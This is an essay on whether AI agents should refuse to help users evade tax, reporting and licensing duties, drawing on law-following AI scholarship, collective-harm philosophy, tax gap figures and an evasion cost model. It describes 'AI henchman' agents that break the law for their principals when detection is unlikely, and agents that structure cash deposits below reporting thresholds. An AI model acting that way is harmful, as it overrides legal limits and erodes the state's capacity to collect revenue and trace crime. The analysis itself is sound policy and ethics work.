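# AI agents, cheap regulatory evasion and the capacity of the state

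## What is the argument, and which legal duties does it concern?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software to carry out tasks, such as filing a return or making a payment, for a person or organisation called its principal. As agents spread, lawyers and AI developers have had to ask what an agent should do when its principal tells it to break the law. Most of their answers concern acts that hurt somebody, like fraud or hacking. Taxes, reporting duties and licences are different because a single breach usually harms no identifiable person. One argument is that agents should still refuse to help with such breaches, because if millions of agents can evade these duties at almost no cost, the state can no longer collect revenue and apply its rules.

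Suppose a self-employed illustrator in the United States uses an agent to prepare her tax return. Several private clients paid her a total of $2,400 over the year, and none of them reported the payments to the tax authority. At a combined rate of 25 per cent, she owes $600 on this income, but she tells the agent to leave it out. An agent that considers only this case has little reason to refuse. The $600 is far too little to affect a public budget or noticeably change another taxpayer's bill, and the illustrator has a use for it.

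If a million people in the illustrator's position used the same agent, the missing tax would come to $600 million a year. With ten million people it would be $6 billion, and the agent's reasoning would be no worse on any of their returns than on hers. Copies of one model tend to treat similar requests alike, so a developer who decides how the agent answers the illustrator has largely decided how it answers everyone like her. Even without such agents, evasion and error together produce a US tax gap (the difference between tax legally owed and tax paid) of hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

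The illustrator wants to commit evasion, which means knowingly breaking a fiscal or administrative duty. If she had forgotten the payments, or the agent had misread a bank statement, the return would contain an error. She would still owe the tax, but nobody would have been dishonest. If the agent had found a deduction for the room she works in, on a reading of the rules that a court might accept, that would be avoidance, which means reducing what one owes by means the law permits or arguably permits.

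Her duty to pay is also a victimless duty, a legal duty whose breach in a single case harms no identifiable person. The term describes only the single breach, and whether many breaches together harm people is in dispute. Ten million omissions would weaken state capacity, a state's practical ability to raise revenue, gather information and apply its own rules. In *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), the International Growth Centre (IGC) describes limited tax capacity as a key constraint on revenue in poorer countries.

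### Loyal agents, law-following agents and henchmen

*Law-Following AI*, by four legal scholars (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), makes the fullest case for agents that refuse illegal instructions. It borrows its framework from agency law. An agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and according to the principal's instructions. Human agents owe that loyalty only within the law. An employee has no duty to carry out an unlawful order and remains answerable for obeying one. A law-following AI would likewise refuse illegal actions even when its principal orders them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that agency law also covers the third parties an agent deals with, whom computer scientists' theories of software agents have left out. For the illustrator's agent, the third party is the tax authority, which has to rely on the information in the return.

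O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind systems that can do "anything a human can do in front of a computer" as well as an expert. Less capable agents can also cause the problem, since an agent can leave a payment off a tax return without matching human experts at everything. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) later accept, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, that actual policy would probably need a broader definition.

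The opposite design, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would do the principal more harm than good. It obeys for the same reason a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, so its restraint depends on the chance of getting caught and the size of the penalty. With $600 at stake and no client having told the authority about the payments, a henchman would probably leave the money out. The two designs therefore behave differently when a breach is small and unrecorded, which is an ordinary situation.

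O'Keefe and colleagues expect healthy demand for AI henchmen. They think most people would be horrified to learn that their agent had seriously hurt someone for their benefit, but many might not mind if it cut a few legal corners. The article's two worked examples are a cyber-extortion scheme and a president who orders an assassination, but an understated tax return is a better example of cutting legal corners than either.

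Developers will not get law-following agents by default, either. Some tell their models in published specifications to comply with applicable law. But in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of research on the subject, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) conclude that developers do not generally design current systems to do so. Twelve models tested in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) followed the rules between 43.5 and 89.5 per cent of the time.

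The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking the illustrator's agent cannot break tax law. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, describes two ways to handle this. Legislators could place real duties on agents without giving them rights, or everyone could keep saying that an agent "broke the law" as shorthand for doing something that would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe prefers real duties because agents may soon act in ways that no human could, which would make the comparison with humans harder to apply. The shorthand works well enough for a single return, since a human preparer who knowingly filed the same false return would be breaking the law, but it works less well for one model that files ten million returns at once. Under either approach, it still matters in practice whether agents behave as the law requires. *Superintelligence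 and Law* (2026) observes that the behaviour of agents that act in the world will either comply with the law or violate it, whatever their legal status.

### What the proposal leaves open

The idea of law-following AI goes back to a series of posts by O'Keefe in 2022. In *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, it meant compliance with some defined set of rules, and O'Keefe thought that obeying all laws was both hard and unnecessary. In their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues also do not ask agents to obey every law, and they say they are uncertain which laws should bind them. They care much more about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) than about niche areas, and much more about murder than jaywalking.

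They would also let an agent take some legal risk by acting in ways that may turn out to be illegal. This matters for tax, where much is arguable. One method they consider is for the agent to predict how a court would rule, without counting on bribing the judge or illegally hiding the evidence, since those would change the outcome without making the conduct legal. The same restriction gives a workable line between avoidance and evasion. Someone who claims the home-office deduction is guessing how a court would rule if it looked, while someone who leaves out the $2,400 is guessing that nobody will look.

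The proposal is firmest about government. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, a shorter statement of the case, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) insist that agents exercising a state's coercive powers must be law-following. They have no strong opinions about private principals like the illustrator. They think law-following agents would be preferable there too, but they stop short of saying that the law should forbid other agents, because police and civil courts can act after the harm. Some participants at the 2025 workshop likewise expected liability rules to discipline private users well enough.

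That reassurance is weak for a victimless duty. A lawsuit needs a plaintiff, and nobody has lost enough from the illustrator's return to bring one. Enforcement is therefore left to the authority, which is limited by its enforcement capacity, the number of cases it can detect, examine and pursue in a given period.

O'Keefe and colleagues come close to this problem when they warn that a state which cannot trust AI agents to follow its prohibitions may have to spend more on enforcement. But they expressly make no claim that lawbreaking will become more common overall once agents are widespread, since that depends on choices that developers and legislators have yet to make. The argument about tax needs at least a conditional claim of that kind, that if agents are willing to evade, there will be more evasion than the state can handle. Its picture of the agent comes from the law-following proposal,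 but its evidence has to come from elsewhere. O'Keefe and colleagues do mention state capacity by name, but they raise the opposite concern, that allowing government to use only demonstrably law-following agents could slow its own adoption of AI.

### Duties that protect no one in particular

Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of which laws should bind an AI agent, if not all of them, as an open design decision. The options they list include property, tort, criminal, constitutional and international law, but not tax. One way to choose is a protective-purpose test, under which a law binds the agent only if it exists to protect people other than the principal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan come close to such a test when they pick out, for government agents, a core of prohibitions that protect "basic human interests, legal rights, and political institutions".

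In many cases, the agent does what most people would want. It refuses to break laws against theft and fraud because they protect others. But it may place a bet for its principal despite a ban on online gambling that exists only to save adults from their own bad bets, because the ban protects nobody else.

Tax fits neither pattern. It mainly pays for public services, which benefit everyone, including the illustrator, rather than anyone in particular. Transaction reporting is even further removed from any victim. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which helps investigators trace the proceeds of other people's crimes. A shopkeeper with honest takings might split a deposit to stay below the threshold, a practice known as structuring. The missing report would not have led investigators to a crime, but the system works only if people cannot opt out at will. Licensing is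 more mixed. An electrician's licence protects customers and their neighbours from fires. A hairdresser's licence may protect clients a little and established hairdressers rather more, and a skilled person who cuts hair without one harms no client.

The result then depends on whether the public at large counts as "people other than the principal". If only identifiable people count, the test excludes tax law and most reporting duties, and the agent may help all ten million. If the public counts, the test covers tax law but also nearly every other statute, because legislators can almost always point to some public benefit. The test would then bind the agent to the hairdressing licence as firmly as to the income tax, so it would no longer distinguish between such laws, which was its appeal.

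*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critique of the proposal, raises a more general difficulty. An agent that follows only the letter of a law will look for strategies that satisfy the wording but defeat the law's function. An agent that follows the spirit must work out the law's purpose, and Hernandez Delgado argues that this takes the kind of contestable moral and social judgement that relying on law was supposed to avoid. The protective-purpose test needs that judgement at every step. The criticism applies strongly to licensing, where a rule's purpose may be unclear, and less to tax, because hardly anyone disputes what an income tax is for. The disagreement about tax is over whether withholding $600 from that purpose wrongs anybody.

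### The argument in five premises

The case for refusal accepts that the agent may be right about the illustrator's return taken alone. It says that this is the wrong thing to judge, and it needs five premises to get there:

1. Small harms count morally when they are spread over a great many people, even if no single person could notice their share.
2. Part of what holds evasion down today is its cost to the evader, apart from any penalty: the time, expertise, fees and moral discomfort it takes.
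3. AI agents remove much of that cost.
4. Enforcement capacity does not grow to match the evasion that follows.
5. The resulting loss of state capacity is serious enough to justify agents in refusing, even against the wishes of the people they serve.

Premise 1 is a moral claim and has nothing to do with AI. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are empirical, and any of them could prove false. Perhaps most people pay their taxes because of third-party reporting, in which an employer or bank tells the authority what they earned. Cheap evasion would then tempt mainly people like the illustrator, whose income no one else reports. Agents may also make honest filing easier, so that some people who now give up on the forms start to comply. And the state can buy the same technology. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes tax authorities as among the most experienced users of AI in the public sector, and according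 to a figure cited by the IGC, 48.5 per cent of tax administrations actively use it. Whether that is enough depends on how fast evasion grows.

Premise 5 combines an empirical forecast of how much capacity a state would lose with a value judgement about whether that loss justifies refusal. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still reject this one because they think refusal treats adults like children or defers too much to a bad government. The answer may also differ between duties. Someone could consistently think that an agent should refuse to hide income from the tax authority but could be allowed to take bookings for an unlicensed hairdresser. The premise therefore has to be defended separately for each kind of duty and for the rule an agent would follow in applying it.

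## Can an act with no victim be wrong because many people do it?

The case for leaving the illustrator's $2,400 off her return is that nobody will notice the missing $600 in tax. It comes to 0.0004 cents for each of 150 million taxpayers. If an act with such small effects cannot be wrong, then premise 1 of the argument for refusal, that widely spread small harms count, is false. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, mostly with examples about pollution, voting and meat. Their arguments support premise 1 more strongly for taxes than for reporting duties.

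### Parfit's moral mathematics

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, blamed the "no difference" defence on mistakes in arithmetic. People ignore very small chances, even of very large effects. They ignore effects that are trivial or imperceptible for each person, even when a great many people bear them. And they judge an act only by its own effects, even when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

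Parfit also rejected one way of correcting these mistakes, which is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group does. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners, while a fifth could save ten people elsewhere. If the fifth joins the four, each person's equal share is twenty lives, which is more than the ten the fifth could have saved elsewhere. But the four would have saved the miners anyway, so ten people die needlessly. For the same reason, dividing the damage from ten million evaders by ten million does not show that the illustrator did harm. Whether she did depends on what would have happened if she had paid.

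Parfit's best-known case is the Harmless Torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. If unnoticeable effects never counted, a thousand people could torture a thousand others without any torturer doing wrong.

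Parfit gave two explanations of what each torturer does wrong. The first is that pain can grow by amounts too small to notice, so each torturer slightly increases the suffering of a thousand people, which adds up to a large harm. The second is that each torturer is wrong to join in knowing that the group's acts together cause great suffering. Parfit believed that pain can grow unnoticeably, but he preferred the second explanation because fewer people would dispute it.

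The explanation by sums is much easier to accept when the loss is money. A loss of money is real even if nobody notices it, and the fractions of a cent add up to exactly $600.

The appeal to the group is weaker than Parfit thought. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Julia Nefsky asks why someone whose act changes nothing should count as a member of the group that does the harm. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she concludes that a reason to act differently has to rest on some influence the act could have on the outcome. She allows that an act can help to bring about an outcome without deciding it, a view she developed in her dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*. But a superfluous act has no such influence, so there is nothing for a moral reason against it to rest on. Anyone who wants to show that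 the illustrator acts wrongly therefore has to say what her $600 could influence.

### The odds of tipping a budget

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan uses the example of a butcher who sells chickens from crates of 25 and orders a new crate whenever another 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a customer who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds. The expected effect of buying one chicken is therefore one more chicken raised and killed.

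The same reasoning applies to a public budget. Suppose a government closes one $1 million service, such as a bus route, for every $1 million of tax it fails to collect. The illustrator's $600 causes a closure only if it pushes the total shortfall past a multiple of $1 million. Without other information, the chance of that is 600 in 1,000,000, or 0.06 per cent. A 0.06 per cent chance of losing a $1 million service is an expected loss of $600. If the government closed services in blocks of $10 million instead, the chance would fall to 0.006 per cent, but the loss would be ten times as large, so the expected loss would still be $600.

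So her $600 does make a difference on average. But she is also $600 better off, so this doesn't settle whether she acts wrongly. On Kagan's argument, if *n* people act in some way, and their acts together do harm *B* and bring gains *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B*/*n* and a gain of *g*/*n*, so it is wrong only if *B* is larger than *g*. Kagan stipulates that a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it. In Parfit's examples, too, the harm is set larger than the gain. A fisherman who overfishes a lake gains a few fish, and the others lose many more.

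Evading tax mostly moves money from the public to the evader. If the bus route is worth $1.5 million to its passengers, the expected harm is $900, which exceeds her gain. If it is worth only $800,000, the expected harm is $480 and, by Kagan's argument, her evasion would be an improvement. Someone who thinks the government wastes what it collects can therefore accept this reasoning and still evade tax. Condemning evasion in general also requires either the belief that public spending is worth more than it costs or a principle of fairness.

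Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes Kagan's calculation, particularly its assumption that people have no other information. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month. For years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time, so the purchase that took sales past 18,000 would lead to 5,000 more shirts. But anyone who knows his sales record also knows that this month's sales will almost certainly not reach that threshold. The expected effect of buying one shirt is therefore close to zero, far below the average of one extra shirt per purchase that Kagan's method would give. Budolfson argues that real supply chains contain similar slack, such as meat that goes out of date and ends up as dog food.

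Governments have slack too. They keep reserves and they borrow, so a few hundred dollars may have almost no chance of closing a bus route this year, in which case 0.06 per cent is too high. But the T-shirt example depends on the shirts falling apart after a month, as Budolfson specifies in a footnote, so the seller never carries stock over. Governments do carry money over, so a reserve that is $600 smaller this year is $600 smaller next year, and a government that borrows the $600 has to repay it with interest. Slack delays the loss and changes who bears it, but doesn't prevent it.

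### A missing dollar and a missing report

A missing report is more like one of Budolfson's T-shirts. When a shopkeeper splits a deposit of honestly earned cash to stay below the $10,000 threshold, the bank doesn't file a report that would probably have sat unread in a database. Its absence costs no one any money, and no later budget has to make up a shortfall.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 million reports fall due in a year and that investigators can rely on the system as long as no more than 5 per cent are missing. If 1 per cent are missing now, another 400,000 would have to disappear before the system failed, and there is almost no chance that the shopkeeper's report would be the one that tipped it over the limit. Budolfson argues similarly that switching off the lights at home lowers the meter reading, but that the change is lost in rounding long before a power company decides how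 much electricity to generate.

A fixed limit of 5 per cent is artificial. Replying to Kagan in 2011, Nefsky argued that some collective harms may have no precise trigger. If every angler in a village takes one fish too many, the stock will lose its ability to recover, but there may be no single fish whose removal caused the loss. According to the blog post *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013), only the word "healthy" is vague here. The stock itself gets slightly worse at recovering with each fish, or every few fish, and these small losses are what matter.

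An investigator who finds no report of large cash deposits by a shop can infer that it probably made none. This inference seldom misleads if one in a hundred shopkeepers with large takings splits deposits to avoid a report, but it is worth little if half of them do. Each additional split deposit makes a missing report slightly weaker evidence, though it is less certain that so slight a weakening harms anybody. Mattias Gunnemyr's *Making a vague difference* (2024) concludes that the leading theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, as Kagan thought, but that an act may cross it without anyone being able to perceive this. It is hard to call a change in the evidence a harm if no investigator could ever detect it and it affects no investigation.

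The shopkeeper still cannot be sure that the missing report will do no harm, because an investigator might one day need it. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) calls treating a tiny chance as no chance at all "rounding to zero". But the expected harm could easily be smaller than the nuisance of filing. Premise 1 therefore has little harm to count for a single missing report about honest money, whereas for tax it has the whole $600.

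### What if everyone did that?

Most people would object to the illustrator more simply, by asking what would happen if everyone did that. Philosophers call this the generalisation argument. Under this argument, an act is wrong if the results would be bad if everyone did the same, even if this particular act does no harm. The evader and the shopkeeper both appear to be in the wrong by this standard, without any calculation of odds.

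It is difficult to decide what counts as "the same". If everyone became an illustrator, nobody would grow food, but that is no reason to give up drawing. David Lyons argued in *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965) that a fair description of an act has to include everything that affects its results, including how many other people are doing it. The shopkeeper is splitting a deposit *while nearly everyone else's reports come in*. If everyone in that position did the same, they could continue only until reports became scarce. The description would then no longer fit, and the act would no longer be permitted. Lyons concluded that, when acts are fully described, the generalisation test gives the same verdicts as looking at the results of each act directly. Parfit saw the same weakness, since a person can rationally want everybody to stop contributing in cases where they know their own contributions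 would be useless.

The generalisation argument therefore cannot show that a breach is wrong if it really has no effect. It leaves only the suspicion that someone who breaks a rule that others keep is taking advantage of them, which is an argument about fairness.

H. L. A. Hart gave this argument its modern form in 1955, and John Rawls developed it in the 1960s as the duty of fair play. When people restrict their own freedom under common rules for a shared benefit, those who enjoy the benefit owe the others the same restraint. The illustrator uses roads and courts that other people's taxes pay for, and by keeping her $600 she avoids paying her share. Fair play gives a reason to object that Kagan's argument lacked, even though her gain is as large as the public's loss, because she made that gain at the expense of people who paid.

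Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot create a debt simply by handing out benefits. Suppose the neighbours set up a public address system and each spends one day a year entertaining the street. Nozick thought that a resident who has enjoyed listening but never agreed to take a turn owes the neighbours nothing when the assigned day arrives. A. John Simmons narrowed the principle of fair play in 1979 by separating benefits that people accept from those they merely receive. On his account, the principle applies to people who sought a benefit out, or who took it willingly, knowing that it came from a cooperative scheme and thinking it worth the burden. Few citizens accept national defence or clean air in this way, because they receive both whatever they do. The illustrator may well have accepted some public services, such as a court that made a client pay her, but that would not easily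 justify her whole tax bill.

These objections are strong if the question is why anyone owes obedience to a state in general. They help the illustrator less, because she needs a reason to be excused from a charge that her neighbours are paying. The resident who refuses in Nozick's street leaves the others without entertainment for one day, whereas a person who avoids a tax leaves others to pay more or go without something.

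In 1975 Jonathan Glover distinguished cases where failing to contribute adds to other people's burden from cases where it doesn't, using an example that Nefsky discusses. If eight people need to push a car uphill and two sit down, the other six have to push harder, which is unfair. If two people stay at home on election day, the other voters don't have to do more. Tax resembles the car case. Nefsky adds a person called Small, who is too weak to make the work easier or the car faster. It would be pointless to tell Small that fairness requires him to push, since his effort relieves nobody. A report on honest takings may be like Small's push. Fairness might require the shopkeeper to help the investigation of crime, but it is hard to see why it would require a useless act.

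### One developer, a million returns

So far the question has been whether one person does wrong, but the developer of an AI agent has to settle it for every user like the illustrator at once. A million such users would withhold $600 million, which could pay for 600 bus routes at $1 million each. Choosing the model's disposition (how it will tend to respond to a given kind of request) is a single decision with a large and foreseeable result, and the developer can see this without Parfit's argument about groups or Kagan's about odds.

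Budolfson's objection also fails here. The T-shirt buyer could ignore the threshold of 18,000 because sales had stayed between 14,000 and 16,000 for years, but someone who orders 5,000 shirts at once takes the total past it. Similarly, compliance records from when people prepared their own returns are a poor guide to what will happen after a popular agent starts helping them to evade. Parfit made the point about nuclear engineers, who would be mad to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per component per day, because many components in many reactors would run that risk a million times within a few days.

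The change matters most for the shopkeeper. If one missing report does no harm, he may do no wrong by splitting his deposit. But an agent that splits deposits for half a million shopkeepers would exceed the margin of 400,000 in the earlier example. It would also split deposits for customers whose money comes from crime, since a money launderer can describe his takings just as the shopkeeper does and the agent cannot independently check. The developer can then have good reason to make the agent refuse something the user could have done alone without wronging anybody.

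The two are choosing between different things, so this is not inconsistent. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers a useful test for moral rules: a harmful outcome counts against a rule only if it comes from people successfully following that rule. If everyone else is determined to do harm regardless, a rule that lets the one remaining person give up is not at fault. Copies of one model are an unusually clear case of a group following the same rule. If "help whenever this one breach makes no difference" produces a large loss when every copy applies it correctly, the rule is bad, even though no copy misjudged its own case.

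Lyons would suggest a more refined rule, under which the agent helps with evasion only while few people are asking. No copy of the agent could apply this rule, because each sees only its own conversation, but the developer can count requests across all conversations and could stop helping after, say, the first 10,000. For tax, that would still cost the public $6 million, and the developer would be giving exemptions to whoever asked first. For harmless reporting breaches, a quota is harder to reject in principle, but the developer would need to know how many more breaches the authority can absorb and how many requests its competitors are granting.

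### Does the user carry the responsibility?

The developer can reply that the illustrator decided to evade, signs the return and is legally responsible for it. A firm that makes spreadsheet software also has millions of customers, some of whom use the software to prepare false accounts, and hardly anyone blames the firm.

The user remains responsible, but the developer can be responsible too, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide between them. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, each shot being enough to kill him. Both are plainly murderers, even though each can say that the man would have died anyway. Similarly, an accountant who knowingly leaves a client's income off a return is not excused because the client asked for it.

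The comparison with spreadsheets does show a limit to the developer's responsibility. A spreadsheet contains no sign that a payment is missing, and its maker could not block false accounts without hindering honest ones. The illustrator, however, told her agent about the payments and then told it to omit them. The developer can train the agent to decline that instruction and still prepare the rest of her return. If the user never mentions the $2,400, the agent has no sign of the omission, so the developer is in much the same position as the spreadsheet's maker and the responsibility falls almost entirely on the user.

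Christopher Kutz, whose theory of complicity Nefsky examines, gives the example of two friends at a picnic, one of whom spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks. Kutz thinks the second friend owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, but is not at fault, since that friend could not have foreseen the damage. A developer who has tested how a model answers requests to hide income is in a different position, because the developer can foresee the resulting damage quite well.

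A better version of the reply is that refusal would prevent only some of the evasion. Some users would leave the income out anyway, by typing the return themselves or by switching to another agent. Parfit's own standard compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, so the developer should not count those users' $600 each. If 900,000 of the million users would have evaded regardless, the decision to help accounts for $60 million rather than $600 million. The figure could be much lower if a free open-weight model, one whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter it, works equally well.

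Developers cannot all use this excuse at once. If five of them offer agents willing to help with evasion and each points to the other four, they are in the position of Parfit's two gunmen, because together they cause a loss that none of them could have prevented alone. Large developers are also few, and each can see what the others do, so they could stop together far more easily than ten million taxpayers could. Still, the strength of the case against a developer depends partly on how many people now pay only because evading is more trouble than it is worth.

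## How much tax goes unpaid, and why do most people pay?

Tax authorities estimate how much tax goes unpaid and on which kinds of income, and economists have tested several explanations of why the amount is not far larger. These estimates and tests bear on premise 2, which holds that the time, expertise, fees and moral discomfort of evading keep evasion down today, independently of any penalty. However, nobody has counted the people who pay their taxes only because evading is more trouble than it is worth.

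### The official figures

In *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax authority, estimates that Americans owed about $4.6 trillion for that year and paid 85 per cent of it voluntarily and on time. The remaining $696 billion is the gross tax gap. Of that, $539 billion comes from returns that were filed on time but understated the tax, $94 billion from people who declared their tax but did not pay it on time, and $63 billion from people who filed late or not at all. The IRS expects to recover $90 billion of the gap through late payments and enforcement, which leaves a net gap of $606 billion.

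These are still the latest US figures. The IRS had planned to publish an estimate for 2023 in the autumn of 2025, but it had not appeared by mid-November 2026 and had no release date, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and wants to know how much of the gap is "addressable". Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when the 2022 projections came out, replies in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that such a review may be worthwhile but is no reason to hold back the scheduled figures.

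In *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026), HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, provisionally estimates the gap at £59.2 billion, or 6.4 per cent of the tax due. Small businesses account for 62 per cent of it. The British figure leaves out most tax that is paid late, so the closest US equivalent is the net gap, at about 13 per cent. The two countries have different taxes and estimate the gap differently, so the higher US figure does not show that Americans are less honest.

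The best-documented figure for the European Union is for value added tax (VAT), which businesses charge on their sales and pass on to the state. Member states failed to collect about €125 billion of VAT in 2023, or 9.5 per cent of what they should have received, according to the European Commission figures in Realtid's *EU tappar över 200 miljarder euro i skatt*. The share ranged from 1 per cent in Austria to 30 per cent in Romania.

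### Estimating what nobody declared

The IRS bases its estimate for individuals on audits of a random sample of returns, most recently for the years 2014 to 2016. Auditors do not find everything, so statisticians estimate what they missed by comparing the findings of more and less thorough auditors. They then project the result to later years, assuming that people misreport at the same rate and that missing tax grows in line with reported tax.

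The steady 85 per cent is therefore largely an assumption. The IRS (2024) attributed the growth of the projected gap to a bigger economy and changing sources of income, "not a change in taxpayer behavior", but its method could hardly have detected a change in how honestly people report. If millions of people had begun to hide more income after 2016, the amounts they reported would have fallen, and the projected gap would have fallen with them. Only new audits could correct this, and they take years to complete, so any effect of AI agents will take a long time to appear in the official US figures.

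Estimates of the tax gap also change for reasons unrelated to taxpayers' behaviour. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reported a projected gap of $688 billion for 2021. A year later the IRS had raised that figure to $708 billion, mostly because of new data on unpaid tax debts. A new way of counting late filers partly offset the increase. The IRS publishes no margin of error, and it lacks good data on partnerships, foreign and illegal income and digital assets. In 2021 Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, suggested that the true gap might be as much as $1 trillion a year (Bell, 2026, *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount*).

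British estimates have changed even more. HMRC first put the gap for 2023-24 at 5.3 per cent and a year later at 6.0 per cent, an increase of £6 billion. For 2022-23 it published 4.8 per cent, then 5.7, then 6.6. These revisions are larger than the rise from 6.0 to 6.4 per cent now reported for the latest year, so the next revision may erase that rise. TaxWatch's *The tax gap seems to be getting worse* (2026) notes that HMRC almost always revises earlier years upwards. HMRC's figures last year showed the gap generally falling since about 2020, whereas the new ones show an overall rise over the past six years.

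Statisticians estimate unpaid VAT from national spending figures rather than from audits of a sample of businesses. They calculate how much VAT a country should have received and subtract what it did receive. The resulting gap includes fraud that no auditor would find, but it also includes VAT lost to honest bankruptcies and miscalculations, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU members lost €90 billion in VAT in 2022* (2024) explains. Statisticians cannot separate these losses from fraud using this method. The Commission first estimated the EU gap for 2022 at €89.3 billion, but the next edition of its report put it at around €101 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore.

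### Mistakes and lies

A tax gap is a poor measure of dishonesty. HMRC attributes 35 per cent of the British gap to failure to take reasonable care, 16 per cent to error and only 12 per cent to evasion. This report uses "evasion" more broadly, to include organised criminal attacks and the hidden economy, which HMRC counts separately. Adding them brings the deliberate share to 26 per cent, according to *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from ICAEW, the accountants' professional body. That is about £15 billion of deliberate lawbreaking, compared with about £30 billion of carelessness and error. Nearly all the rest comes from unpaid debts and disagreements about what the law requires.

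The division is rough. HMRC's *7. Tax gaps* (2025), which uses the previous year's figures, calls it illustrative and based partly on assumptions and expert judgement. An auditor who finds a missing invoice can rarely tell whether the trader forgot it or left it out deliberately. Some of what HMRC calls carelessness is probably not entirely innocent. But honest mistakes can also favour the taxpayer, because forgetting to record a payment is easier than recording one that never arrived.

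The IRS does not estimate how much of its tax gap is deliberate. GAO's first estimate of deliberate losses, in *Tax Fraud* (2026), was between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of the tax owed. This cannot be read as a share of the $696 billion gap, because GAO also counted tax lost in the shadow economy, meaning activity that people purposely hide from the government, and the official gap covers such activity only in part. Reilly reports in *Tax fraud could cost US more than $300 billion annually, GAO finds* that Bisignano disputes the estimate, objecting that GAO's definition of fraud includes common non-compliance that has other explanations.

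Mistakes account for a large share of unpaid tax, and honest AI agents could prevent many of them. HMRC believes that 55 per cent of small companies may be filing incorrect returns. In Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up*, Emma Rawson of the Association of Taxation Technicians sees significant scope to improve compliance through better support, clearer guidance and simpler processes. An agent that reads a trader's bank statements and asks about a deposit missing from the accounts would supply some of that support. If agents recovered a quarter of the £30 billion that Britain loses to carelessness and error, the £7.5 billion gained would be enough to offset a doubling of what HMRC classes as evasion.

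Agents could therefore shrink the tax gap overall even if some of them helped people evade. That would be a good reason to welcome agents into tax preparation, but it would not justify designing them to help with evasion, since an agent that refuses to hide income can correct mistakes just as well.

### Evasion as a bet

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published the standard economic model of tax evasion in 1972. They treated evasion as a gamble in which the taxpayer weighs the tax saved against the chance of an audit and a penalty. Their model based the penalty on the income hidden. In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that penalties are often based on the tax evaded, and that using this rule makes the model simpler.

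Let *T* be the tax that someone could evade, *p* the probability of an audit that discovers it, and *s* the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. Let *c* be the cost of evading, expressed in money. If no audit comes, which has a probability of 1 − *p*, the evader keeps *T*. If one does come, the evader has to hand over *T* after all and pay a penalty of *sT* on top. The average gain before counting *c* is therefore

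(1 − *p*)*T* − *psT* = *T*(1 − *p*(1 + *s*))

A risk-neutral person, meaning someone who cares only about the average result, evades when this is larger than the cost:

*T*(1 − *p*(1 + *s*)) > *c*

For the illustrator, *T* is $600. The US civil penalty for fraud is 75 per cent of the unpaid tax, so *s* is 0.75. The IRS audits well under 1 per cent of individual returns, but suppose *p* is 1 per cent. Her average gain from leaving the income out is then $600 × (1 − 0.0175), or $589.50. By this calculation, she is better off leaving it out unless the trouble and discomfort of doing so outweigh that gain.

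If evading cost nothing apart from the penalty, honest reporting would leave a taxpayer better off on average only when *p* was above 1/(1 + *s*), which here is 57 per cent. No country audits close to that share of its taxpayers. With *c* at zero and *p* at the audit rate, the model predicts that nearly everybody would hide nearly everything, yet Americans voluntarily pay 85 per cent of what they owe. Dislike of risk does not explain the difference, because even a very cautious person would take the illustrator's bet, which wins $600 ninety-nine times in a hundred and costs her $450 once. Criminal charges over sums of this size are rare, so fear of prosecution probably does not explain it either.

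The formula also shows that a fixed cost of evading, *c*, mainly deters people from evading small sums. Without *c*, the size of *T* would not affect whether evasion pays, but with it, evasion pays only when *T* exceeds *c*/(1 − *p*(1 + *s*)). If evading costs $100 in effort and worry, the illustrator gains only by hiding more than about $102 of tax. An AI agent's help might cut that cost to $10, which would lower the minimum to about $10.

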